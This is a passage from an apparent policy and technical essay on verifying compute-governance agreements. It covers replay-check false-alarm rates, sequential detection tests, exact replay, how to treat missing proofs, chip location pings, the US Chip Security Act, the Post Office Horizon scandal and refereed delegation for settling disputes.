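In 2023 Shavit made the protection of honest operators a formal requirement. The Verifier's procedure must accept any true training transcript with probability above 1 − δ, so the false-alarm rate for a whole record must be below δ. Here δ is a small probability, not a distance as before. Shavit did not propose a value for δ, and he left open the problem of finding a procedure that meets this requirement and also resists forgery.

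A check that rarely rejects honest records must fail honest segments far more rarely. Suppose the Verifier reruns 300 segments and rejects the record if any of them fails. If an honest segment fails one time in 1,000, the Verifier will reject about 26 percent of honest records. To keep that below 1 percent, an honest segment may fail only about once in 30,000 reruns. Rerunning more segments catches more cheating, but it also gives an honest Prover more chances to fail.

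### Calibrating on honest hardware

Karvonen and colleagues report the most detailed error rates for a tolerance of this kind. They studied inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, rather than training. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the Verifier knows the seed that generated the random numbers, it can repeat the calculation and check whether it gets the same token.

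Honest runs agreed on more than 98 percent of tokens. Where runs disagree, the method measures how far the Verifier's preferred token was ahead of the one the provider returned. It averages this gap over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set using runs they knew to be honest.

The experiments used three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters and collected about a million tokens per model from each of nine configurations, five honest and four deliberately wrong. The honest ones used different chips, different ways of dividing the work between chips, or different software. The comparison of detectors allowed at most 1 percent of honest batches to fail. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the method scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens at detecting a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. Subtler changes,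 such as storing the model's working memory at 8-bit precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

With the largest model, it was hard to decide what counts as honest. One honest configuration, which used a different software package, differed from the reference about as much as the version with 8-bit working memory did, so a threshold that allowed for the package would also allow for the memory compression. Karvonen and colleagues left the package out of their main honest group and acknowledged that users must decide which differences are acceptable noise. Even without it, variation between two types of NVIDIA chip hid the smallest errors they tested, including a slight change in how random the model's choices were. When the Verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, it detected those errors reliably with a few thousand tokens.

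An agreement could therefore reduce both kinds of error by having the Verifier keep a matching machine for each approved configuration. An operator would then have to get a new configuration approved before changing software, even for a legitimate reason, or risk failing the check.

The 1 percent figure is a setting the researchers chose, not a failure rate observed in the field. At 10,000 checks a day, it would produce 100 false alarms. It also covers only numerical noise. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the company's models from choosing the most likely tokens. Flagging that bug would have correctly identified a faulty computation, but under a rule against undeclared training it would still have been a false alarm. The f in the formula must include false alarms caused by bugs and hardware faults, so it will be higher than the rate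 at which the detector mistakes noise for a deviation.

### Checks that never stop

Oversight would involve repeated checks over years, and small error rates add up. If each check has an independent 1 percent chance of failing an honest operator, about 92 percent of honest operators will fail at least once in 250 checks.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) try to detect a compromised server that leaks a model's weights through its answers. Like Karvonen and colleagues, they replay each response on a trusted machine with the same seed. They tested 250 honest responses from each of four open models.

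| Model | Honest tokens that did not match | Honest responses with at least one mismatch | Honest streams flagged by the per-token alarm | Honest streams flagged by the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 98.4–100% | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 100% | 0% |

If a check required every token to match, honest operators would fail it on 41.2 to 87.2 percent of responses. Failing it would therefore be only weak evidence of a violation.

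The per-token alarm comes from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which sorts tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token, which flagged nearly every honest stream of 250 responses. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier method, because Rinberg and colleagues left operators to decide how to combine results over time.

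The result is unsurprising because the 250 honest responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B contained about 70,000 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues give their false-positive rate as below 10^-2 in the abstract but as 10^-2 percent, or 10^-4, in their list of contributions. Even at the lower rate, if it applies to each token, about seven tokens would be false alarms.

The new test keeps a running total of evidence instead of relying on one token. It first measures the lead at each mismatch, meaning the gap between the two leading tokens. Honest mismatches mostly occur when the lead is so small that a rounding difference could reverse the tokens' order. Roughly 10 to 40 percent of honest tokens did not match where the lead was smallest, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent where it was largest. The researchers defined seven events, each occurring when a response contains a mismatch with a lead above a certain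 threshold. They used 125 honest responses to set the thresholds and another 125 to estimate how often each event happens in honest traffic. Because a sample this small can understate the true rate by chance, they used q, a cautious upper bound on that rate.

For each event, the evidence starts at 1. After every response, the test multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The number λ works like the size of a bet. The test chooses it from earlier responses only, and sets it to zero unless the event has been occurring more often than q.

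Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5, the largest value the method would allow. A response with the event multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a response without it halves the evidence. If an honest server triggers the event one time in ten, the evidence stays the same on average, since 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. If a server triggered it every other time, the evidence would grow by a factor of 2.75 every two responses and pass 200 after about a dozen responses. The study averages the evidence for its seven events and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200.

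The number 200 comes from Ville's inequality, a theorem about gambling. A gambler who starts with one dollar, cannot go into debt, and plays only fair or unfavorable games has at most a 1-in-200 chance of ever holding 200 dollars, no matter how long they play. For an honest server, the evidence behaves like the gambler's money, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 0.5 percent. The researchers allow another 0.5 percent for the chance that one of the upper bounds is too low. The total probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1 percent over the whole life of the monitor, even if the Verifier looks at the result after every response.

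None of the 1,000 honest streams for each model triggered the new test. In their original order, the honest responses never raised the evidence above about 1.2. This agrees with the theory but adds little independent support, because the researchers built all 1,000 streams for each model by drawing repeatedly from the same 250 responses. They do not claim that the streams represent 1,000 separate servers.

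The 1 percent limit therefore rests mainly on the mathematics, which assumes that the rates measured during calibration still hold for later honest traffic. For them to hold, the mix of user requests, the model, the chips and the software must all stay the same. A software update or a new group of users could break this assumption without any wrongdoing, and the Verifier would then have to recalibrate. Someone must also know that the server was honest during calibration. This is the hardest condition to meet in AI oversight, since the Prover usually owns the server and would benefit if noisy calibration runs raised the allowance.

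The test also missed some deliberate deviations. It caught one kind in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. For subtler kinds, tested in twelve combinations of model and intensity, it caught every stream in three combinations, some streams in another three, and none in the remaining six within 250 responses. It did worst on the two mixture-of-experts models, whose honest behavior was noisier and so required a larger allowance. The researchers caution that four models are too few to attribute this to the mixture-of-experts design.

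For a fleet of 10,000 servers with a monitor on each, a 1 percent lifetime limit on each monitor's chance of a false alarm means at most 100 false alarms expected in total. The daily check described earlier would produce that many in about 100 days and then keep producing more. Even with the lifetime limit, an alarm would not establish guilt. If one server in 1,000 would ever deviate, the monitors caught 99 percent of those, and the false-alarm rate were the full 1 percent, only about 9 percent of alarms would be real deviations.

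### Prospects for exact replay

If an honest rerun matched the original to the last bit, the Verifier could set the tolerance to zero, and rounding would no longer cause false alarms or help hide violations. Until recently, exact replay looked impractical for large models, but several systems from 2026 have achieved it at modest scale.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can replay any step on different hardware, including consumer graphics cards and Apple computers, and get identical bits. Their software adds numbers in the same order on all hardware and calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The order of the training data also does not depend on how many machines take part. They publish a hash for each of the run's roughly 81,000 steps.

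Training with the reproducible operations was 6.8 times slower than with optimized standard software on one server of eight H100 chips, and 5.2 times slower on six servers. The gap narrowed partly because the standard software made poor use of a slow network. At 5.2 times slower, the 46-day run from the first section would take about eight months on the same chips. The developer took these measurements itself, and its library of reproducible operations is proprietary, so a Verifier would have to examine the library before relying on it.

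Exact replay adds much less overhead if the Verifier uses the same type of chip as the Prover. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that fixing the order of sums regardless of batch size reduces the speed of matrix multiplication, the main operation in these models, by about 20 percent. It also describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as deterministic end to end. If that is accurate, at least one leading developer already trains in a way that could support exact checks on matching hardware.

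*Hawkeye* (2026) instead leaves the Prover's software unchanged. It reproduces the arithmetic of NVIDIA's matrix units bit for bit on a CPU, provided the Verifier knows which chip did the original work. The Prover loses almost no speed, but the method covers matrix multiplication, not every operation in training.

For fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports that all 2,100 steps tested on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters replayed exactly. In the two models compared with ordinary training, accuracy differed by at most 0.011 percentage points. If the steps were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.14 percent, or about 140 failures in a run of 100,000 steps.

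Exact replay also requires very complete records. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what an operator must save to reproduce a model's output, including the versions of the drivers and mathematical libraries, the number and arrangement of the chips, the numerical precision, the contents of the cache, the order of requests, and the other requests in each batch. The paper calls these "necessary controls" and says a match can still fail if one operation is nondeterministic or the two environments are not equivalent. An honest operator who forgot to record a driver update could therefore fail an exact check that it would have passed with a small tolerance.

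Even with exact replay, an honest operator would fail the check if its chip had silently made an error. With a tolerance of zero, a flipped bit would cause a failure even if its effect was too small to matter to the model, and the check would fail again each time the Verifier repeated the step on a working chip.

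## Missing proofs and the burden of proof

A Verifier who receives a wrong value can examine it, but one who receives no proof knows only that it is missing. If nobody can explain why the proof is missing, the burden of proof determines which side loses.

### Outage, delay, refusal and loss

Four different events can have the same result, a missing proof. In an outage, the equipment that makes or sends the proof stops working. In a delay, the proof arrives after its deadline. In a refusal, the Prover could supply the proof but declines to. In a loss of records, the proof or its underlying data once existed but no longer does.

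Suppose the network link between a data center and the Verifier fails for six hours. If the chips keep signing and storing reports, the proofs will arrive late, but if storage fills up and the chips overwrite old reports, those records are lost. A Prover who wants to refuse without admitting it could also unplug the link and call it an outage. The Verifier can test that claim by requesting the same reports through another route, such as an inspector who collects them on site, because a Prover whose only problem is the network has little reason to object.

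The value of a late proof depends on whether the delay gave the Prover a chance to fabricate it. If a company committed to its training transcript on time, it can hand the transcript over a month later with little loss of evidential value. Without that commitment, it could have used the month to fabricate the transcript. Some proofs, such as the location checks described below, are worthless when late because their timing is the evidence.

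Lost records are harder to judge, since a company whose storage failed and one that deliberately destroyed its files will give the same account. If the failure also destroyed unrelated business records, it was probably genuine. A loss confined to the three weeks the Verifier had just asked about would be much more suspicious. Either way, the Verifier lacks the information and may have to rebuild an inventory from other evidence.

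### The argument from silence

The case for treating silence as guilt has three premises:

1. Honest Provers can nearly always produce the proof.
2. Producing it costs them little.
3. Only violators gain from silence.

If all three hold, a missing proof indicates a violation. Courts reason similarly when they draw an adverse inference, concluding that a party withheld evidence because it would have hurt that party's case.

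How strongly a missing proof suggests a violation depends on how often honest Provers fail to produce one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 Provers are violators and none of the 10 submits a proof. If 1 percent of the honest Provers also fail to produce one, about half of the Provers with missing proofs are violators. If 10 percent of the honest Provers fail, that share drops to about 9 percent. The same formula applies to any failed check.

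A compliant chip can nearly always produce a proof, but a large fleet will always have some chips that can't. At the failure rate cited earlier, a cluster of 100,000 chips has one failure every half hour, or 48 a day. If each takes a week to repair, about 340 chips are out of service at any time without anyone having broken a rule. A missing proof from one chip is therefore weak evidence of a violation, but a month without proofs from a company's whole fleet is much harder to explain by faults.

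How difficult and revealing a proof is depends on what the Verifier asks for. A signed firmware report takes seconds and reveals almost nothing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says location checks would confirm a chip's approximate region without revealing its models, data or computations. A training transcript would expose far more, and the trusted clusters meant to protect it do not yet exist at scale. An honest company may refuse to provide one because it promised its customers secrecy, and a government may refuse because it runs military work on the same chips. If the Verifier then offers a less intrusive check and the Prover rejects that too, the refusal is more suspicious because secrecy is a weaker excuse.

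The claim that only violators gain from silence is the weakest of the three. An honest Prover may want to hide a security breach, an embarrassing bug or a technician's unauthorized firmware. A state may refuse because it does not want to set a precedent for later requests. Violators often have reason to avoid silence. Shavit's covert adversary, for example, would rather submit a convincing false record than draw attention by leaving a gap. Silence may therefore come more often from careless or stubborn Provers than from the most capable violators.

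The argument fails altogether if the Verifier demands proof that something, such as secret training, did not happen, because nobody can meet that demand. A company can account for every hour of every chip the Verifier knows about, but it cannot show that it owns no others. If it opens one suspected site to inspectors, the Verifier can name another. A fair demand has to specify a chip, a period and a document, such as the transcript for the weights that a certain chip logged on March 3. The Verifier can learn something from a company's failure to meet a demand like that.

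### Refusal as a separate breach

Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal itself a procedural violation, and a middle position builds on this option. The agreement would list the proofs that are due, the deadline for each and a protected way to submit them. A Prover who misses a deadline must deliver the proof late or give a reason that the Verifier can check, for instance by handing over the dead chip. A Prover who does neither has refused and faces the consequence for that alone, without the Verifier making any finding about what the chips computed.

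This divides the burden of proof into two parts that lawyers already distinguish. The Prover has the burden of production, so it must supply specified evidence. The Verifier has the burden of persuasion, so it must show that a violation occurred. This division makes sense because the Prover controls its own chips and records, while the Verifier makes the accusation.

A violator might refuse to supply a proof if the penalty for refusing is lighter than the penalty for an undeclared run. An agreement can reduce this incentive by increasing the penalty until the Prover supplies the proof, though how the penalties for silence and contradiction should compare depends on the whole scale of responses. Whatever the penalty, a rule that silence proves nothing will make some violations impossible to prove, because the Prover may hold the only evidence.

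An operator's refusal to explain missing proofs can still support other evidence, though it cannot replace it. If a hall's chips stop reporting while its power meters show them running at full load, a chip outage is no longer a plausible explanation, and the Verifier can reasonably give weight to the operator's refusal to explain.

### How a reply limits a chip's distance

Chip location checks are the closest real-world test of these ideas. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In these checks, the Prover is the exporter or the chip's owner, and the rule concerns where a chip is rather than what it computes.

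In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. If the round trip takes time t and signals travel at speed v, the chip's distance d from the server cannot exceed

d ≤ vt / 2

Signals in ordinary optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. A cautious Verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so even at that speed a chip there would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

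A fast reply rules out distant locations, but a slow reply doesn't show that it came from far away, because a busy network or an indirect route can delay a reply even from the next building. The Verifier can ping many times and keep only the fastest reply, which removes most false alarms caused by brief congestion. Repeated pinging would not help a site with a permanently slow connection or no trusted server nearby.

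A chip may also fail to answer, and the Verifier sees the same lack of a reply whatever the cause. The chip could be switched off, in storage, on its way to a repair shop, or in a secure facility with no outside connection. A firewall may block the message, an update may have broken the software that replies, or the trusted server may be down. Somebody may also have smuggled the chip abroad and disconnected it.

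A fast reply is evidence of a chip's location only if no other device holds the key that signs it. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A small computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. They propose identifying chips by features of the hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small-scale tests.

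People can easily overread a location signal. In October 2026, the security firm Lava found monitoring pages for 32 Nvidia B300 chips open to the public internet, at addresses that appeared to be in China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava cautioned that a proxy or tunnel could have routed traffic through China from chips elsewhere, and that the finding did not establish an export violation. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* calls the chips illegal, though the article says Lava could not pinpoint them. Signed replies fast enough to exclude China would have been good evidence that the chips were elsewhere, but slow replies would not have settled where they were.

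### Leads, not verdicts

In October 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, a report on using location checks to enforce export controls. The report required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Of the five categories it reviewed, only physical inspections and one kind of geolocation, the ping, met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and satellite positioning all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

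CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. CSET still concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, told Tavenner that pings have "serious limitations" and that inspections are especially useful for follow-up enforcement. He expects location checks to produce leads for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, and to make smuggling more expensive. He thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

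Treating a failed ping as a lead is sensible because a ping can fail for many innocent reasons. It also keeps location separate from other questions. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) distinguishes checks on where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China, and even a perfect location check would return the same result in both cases.

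An earlier study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, mentions that future chips might allow a stronger response, with regulators remotely locking or slowing chips in restricted places. Because the location check can easily fail for innocent reasons, an automatic lock would sometimes shut down a lawful data center because its network was slow.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

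In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming US law, but Congress had not yet passed it. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the final version of the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it could consist of facility inspections, company statements or pings. A company's own statement, however, would not meet CSET's criteria.

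The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had said the tracking requirements might be infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told reporters that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet the requirements, but never in writing. According to Eastland, Nvidia has since announced that foreign companies renting out its chips must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chip locations for US government audits. This weakens the claim that the requirements might be infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

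If a chip is not where it should be, the Chip Security Act mainly requires a report. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the relevant clause of the committee's text, which directs the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring that the Bureau be notified whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip "has not been illegally diverted". The rule must allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, and it must cover evidence of tampering. The clause does not presume that a chip has been smuggled when this confirmation is missing. The bill also does not require companies to build in remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

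This goes further than the bill's first draft. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the 2025 version as requiring exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use. An exporter would not have had to report a chip that had merely stopped responding, whereas the committee's wording makes the missing confirmation itself reportable. This resembles the middle position, since the exporter has to account for the missing confirmation and the government still has to prove smuggling.

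The weak point is the volume of reports. If mechanisms covered 10 million chips and one in 1,000 remained unresponsive beyond the repair period, the Bureau would receive 10,000 reports. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau's resources as extremely constrained. A longer repair period would reduce the number of reports but give smugglers more time to move a chip before anyone had to report it. The committee's text leaves the length of that period to the final rule.

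### Exploiting an allowance for gaps

A Verifier who wants to spare honest operators might let a fixed share of chips go unproved each day. A 2 percent allowance on 100,000 chips would excuse 2,000 chips a day, or 730,000 chip-days a year. The sample run of 2 × 10^25 operations needs about 230,000 chip-days at full speed, so a Prover could complete three such runs a year on the excused chips without exceeding the allowance.

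The daily total cannot reveal this, but the pattern of gaps might. Suppose the Verifier divides the fleet into 100 blocks of 1,000 neighboring chips. If each chip independently had a 2 percent chance of being silent, a block would have 20 silent chips on average, and nearly every block would have between 7 and 33. A simple test is the ratio

D = variance of the block counts / mean of the block counts

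D is close to 1 for random gaps. If all 2,000 silent chips were instead in four blocks of 500, D would be about 485.

Gaps can also cluster in time. If silence were random from one day to the next, only about 40 of today's 2,000 silent chips would be silent again tomorrow. An undeclared training run would keep most of the same chips busy for weeks, because moving the work every day would slow it down, and training is fastest on chips with fast links between them.

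Neither kind of clustering proves a violation. A failed switch can stop a whole block of chips from sending proofs, and a broken chip sends none until somebody repairs it. The Verifier therefore has to compare the pattern with repair records, returned parts and electricity use. Electricity use helps because chips in a training run draw a lot of power, while chips that have lost power draw none.

A patient violator could scatter its silent chips to look random, though this would slow its run. Surprise inspections are a better way to catch this. If half of the 2,000 silent chips were working on an undeclared run, an inspector who checked 10 of them at random would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding none of the offending chips, provided that the inspector could recognize one. The visits must come at short notice, or the operator can remove the evidence. For this reason, Rehman criticizes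 the Chip Security Act, which provides only for "periodic" audits.

Shrinking the allowance would help only up to a point. A run at the limit of 10^25 operations needs about 115,000 chip-days, so an allowance too small to hide one would have to be about 0.3 percent of the fleet. Honest operators could easily exceed that. If 2 to 5 percent of chips failed each month, the range cited earlier for hardware in IBM's clusters, and each repair took a week, 0.5 to 1.2 percent of chips would be out of service at any time. No single percentage would both protect honest operators and rule out a secret run, so the Verifier would have to excuse gaps based on the explanations for them rather than how many there are.

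### Horizon and the presumption that the computer is right

All of these tests rely on the Verifier's own record of which chips answered. Britain's Post Office trusted a record of its own too much. In 1999 it began to introduce Horizon, a computerized accounting system for its branches. It held subpostmasters, who ran the branches, responsible for shortfalls that Horizon showed. Many of these were software errors rather than missing money, but the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters for theft and false accounting, and threatened others until they paid.

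Until the late 1990s, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required English prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed dropping the requirement. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* reports that the Post Office supported the change and called the rule "somewhat onerous". After the requirement was dropped, courts presumed a computer was reliable unless the defendant produced evidence that it wasn't.

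A subpostmaster could rarely produce that evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* says the Post Office knew of bugs that a branch operator could not have seen, but did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. It also reports the lawyer Paul Marshall's criticism that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are visible to the operator or caused by the operator's input. Silent data corruption in AI hardware is a counterexample to that assumption.

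Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, with many more people prosecuted, while Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions. Before Horizon, convictions had averaged six a year. Computer Weekly puts the later increase at 766 percent, which implies about 52 a year. Such a sudden rise after new software was introduced should have prompted the Post Office to test the software before accusing its staff, even though better detection of real theft might have explained part of the rise.

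A High Court case brought by a group of subpostmasters ended in December 2019, after establishing that computer errors had caused shortfalls. Courts began to overturn convictions in 2021, and Parliament passed an Act in 2024 to quash most of the rest. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption in January 2025, including on whether prosecutors should have to show that software works, but Computer Weekly still described the rules as unchanged in December 2025.

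Horizon's records were contradictory rather than missing, but the accused were like a Prover who cannot explain a gap, because they were told to account for a discrepancy caused by a system that somebody else controlled. An AI company would have the same problem if the Verifier's server had dropped the company's replies and only the Verifier could read the server's logs. The burden of production should therefore fall on whichever side holds the evidence. The Prover would have to explain its chips and records, and the Verifier would have to show that its servers, software and reference lists were working.

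Requiring the Verifier to prove that its system works for every daily check would be slow, and the Ministry of Justice raised the same concern about prosecutions with large volumes of digital evidence. The Verifier could reasonably presume that its system works when asking routine questions, and prove it before making an accusation. The ministry also cautioned, according to Legal Cheek, that new rules of evidence would not fix a deliberate failure to disclose, which is what happened at the Post Office. An AI agreement would also have to require the Verifier to give its error logs and a list of known bugs to any Prover it accuses.

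## How a disputed failure can be settled

An accused Prover who has the Verifier's error logs can contest a failed check. The dispute usually mixes three questions: whether the check ran correctly, what caused the failure, and whether that cause breaches the rule.

In the example of the 40 chips with an unknown firmware hash, anyone with the signed reports and the reference list can repeat the comparison and get the same answer. This settles whether the check ran correctly, which is the only question computation alone can settle. Establishing why the firmware changed requires physical evidence and testimony, including the tests described earlier for separating faults, bugs and tampering. Whether a technician's unapproved firmware breaches the agreement depends on its terms. It makes sense to repeat the comparison first, because that is usually the easiest step, and if the original check was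 faulty there may be nothing left to dispute.

### Finding the one step in dispute

A referee can repeat an attestation check in seconds, but a re-execution is harder to repeat. The Prover and the Verifier may each have spent days on the same computation and reached different results, and the referee may not have the hardware to run it a third time.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, addressed a similar problem. A client with a weak computer hires several cloud servers to do the same job and gets different answers. Their method, refereed delegation, guarantees that the client can identify the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. With two parties it works as follows:

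1. Each party records the state of the computation after every step and commits to these states with hashes.
2. The referee confirms that the parties agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one.
3. The referee asks both for the hash of the state halfway through. If the hashes match, the referee keeps the second half of the computation. If they differ, the referee keeps the first half.
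4. The referee halves the remaining stretch in the same way until one step is left.
5. The referee runs that step and compares the result with the two claims.

Suppose a computation has eight steps and one party cheats at step 6. The parties' hashes after step 4 match, so the referee narrows the search to steps 5 to 8. The hashes after step 6 differ, which leaves steps 5 and 6. The hashes after step 5 match, which leaves step 6. A computation of *n* steps needs about log₂ *n* rounds, so a million steps need 20 rounds and two million need 21.

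A dishonest party can lie in any round, but this only changes the step at which the referee catches the lie. The part of the computation still being searched always begins with a state both parties accept and ends with one they dispute. When only one step is left, at least one party must have claimed a wrong result for it.

Canetti and his co-authors built a prototype for Windows programs and ran it on commercial cloud servers. The longer journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a method that needs only one round but works for a narrower class of computations.

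### Adapting the method to AI training

Recording the state of a large model is slow. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) reports that hashing the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. Doing this after each of 100,000 training steps would take about 17 days.

In their system, each party therefore saves only a few states, say 20, spread evenly over the run. The referee compares all 20 pairs of hashes at once and finds the first pair that differs. Both parties then rerun only the stretch between that state and the one saved before it, again saving 20 states, and repeat this until one training step is left. The reruns add up to 1/20 + 1/400 + ..., or just over 5 percent of the original work. With 100 saved states, the share falls to about 1 percent, but the 8-billion-parameter model would then need a few terabytes of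 storage instead of a few hundred gigabytes. Liu and Sharma instead reduce the work of recording by hashing a small projection of the weights, which is fast enough to do at every update.

Running one training step of a large model is still too much work for a weak referee. Verde therefore divides the step into individual operations, such as matrix multiplications, and compares the hashes of their inputs and outputs to find the first operation in dispute. If the parties disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to a state the parties have already accepted. The referee has to run the operation only if the parties agree on it and its inputs but not on its output. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the whole step.

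Refereed delegation assumes that both parties have done the entire computation. No Verifier could realistically repeat a 46-day training run, but it can repeat a short segment between two saved copies of the weights. If the segment has 1,000 steps, the parties can find the disputed step by halving the segment ten times.

The guarantee also fails if both parties are wrong, because the referee then proves one of them wrong and accepts the other's false result. Arun and colleagues warn that parties may collude or have related faults, for instance because they use the same data center. A Prover and a Verifier are unlikely to collude, but they may well run the same defective driver.

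An honest party can lose the dispute. If a chip silently returned a wrong number, the referee would find the operation where it happened, but the error would look the same as a deliberate change. The method shows whose calculation was wrong, and the parties still have to investigate why.

### When both sides are honest and disagree

Refereed delegation works only if honest parties get identical results. With ordinary AI software, rounding can make two honest runs differ within the first few operations. The halving search would then lead the referee to a harmless rounding difference. If one party had also cheated later in the run, the referee might never reach the step where it cheated.

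Arun and colleagues deal with this by fixing the order of arithmetic on every chip. On one type of data-center chip, this made training take 67 percent longer for a 1-billion-parameter model and about four times as long for a much smaller one. Their software worked only on single chips and with 32-bit numbers, which are more precise than those most large training runs use. Most of the team worked at Gensyn, the company behind the exactly replayable training run described earlier.

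*TAO* (Yao, Su et al., 2025) instead allows small differences. It sets two limits on the error of each operation. The wider limit is the largest rounding error possible under the rules of computer arithmetic. The narrower limit is based on measurements from several types of chip, and for language models it was 100 to 1,000 times tighter. During the search, the challenger looks for the first part of the computation where the results differ by more than the narrower limit.

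When a single operation remains, a result outside the wider limit is certainly wrong. If the result is inside it, a small committee votes on whether it also meets the narrower limit, because an attacker can hide changes between the two. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter language model, up to 2.4 percent of attacks succeeded against the wider limit alone, and none succeeded against the narrower one. The method added only 0.3 percent to the model's response time. These tests covered the use of finished models, so they do not show how well the limits would work over a long training run.

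Computation can settle whether a check ran correctly if the check can be replayed exactly. If the replay is allowed a tolerance, the parties must first agree on how much error to accept, and the vote of TAO's committee gives the right answer only if most of its members are honest. An agreement should therefore set the tolerance before any dispute begins, because afterwards each side will know which value helps it.

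### Examining evidence without exposing secrets

Verde's referee can see the model and its training data, and TAO is designed for models whose weights are public. An AI company accused of secret training would rarely accept either condition. The company would have to put its evidence somewhere the Verifier can test it but not take it away.

Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides could share control of a small data center for this purpose. The Verifier would supply, guard and operate the computers so that the Prover could not rig the results. The Prover would control what leaves the building to prevent the Verifier from stealing the model. Its guards would supervise the operators, search people for storage devices as they left, and block outside wires and radio signals, which may require a metal enclosure around the room.

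The Verifier may need the same type of chip to repeat the Prover's work exactly, but it may suspect that the manufacturer has hidden something in the chip. It could instead imitate the chip in software on a trusted processor. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would be around 10,000 times slower, which rules it out for a whole training run. But the slowdown matters much less once refereed delegation has reduced the dispute to one operation, since an operation that took a thousandth of a second would take about ten seconds. *Hawkeye* already imitates NVIDIA's matrix arithmetic in this way.

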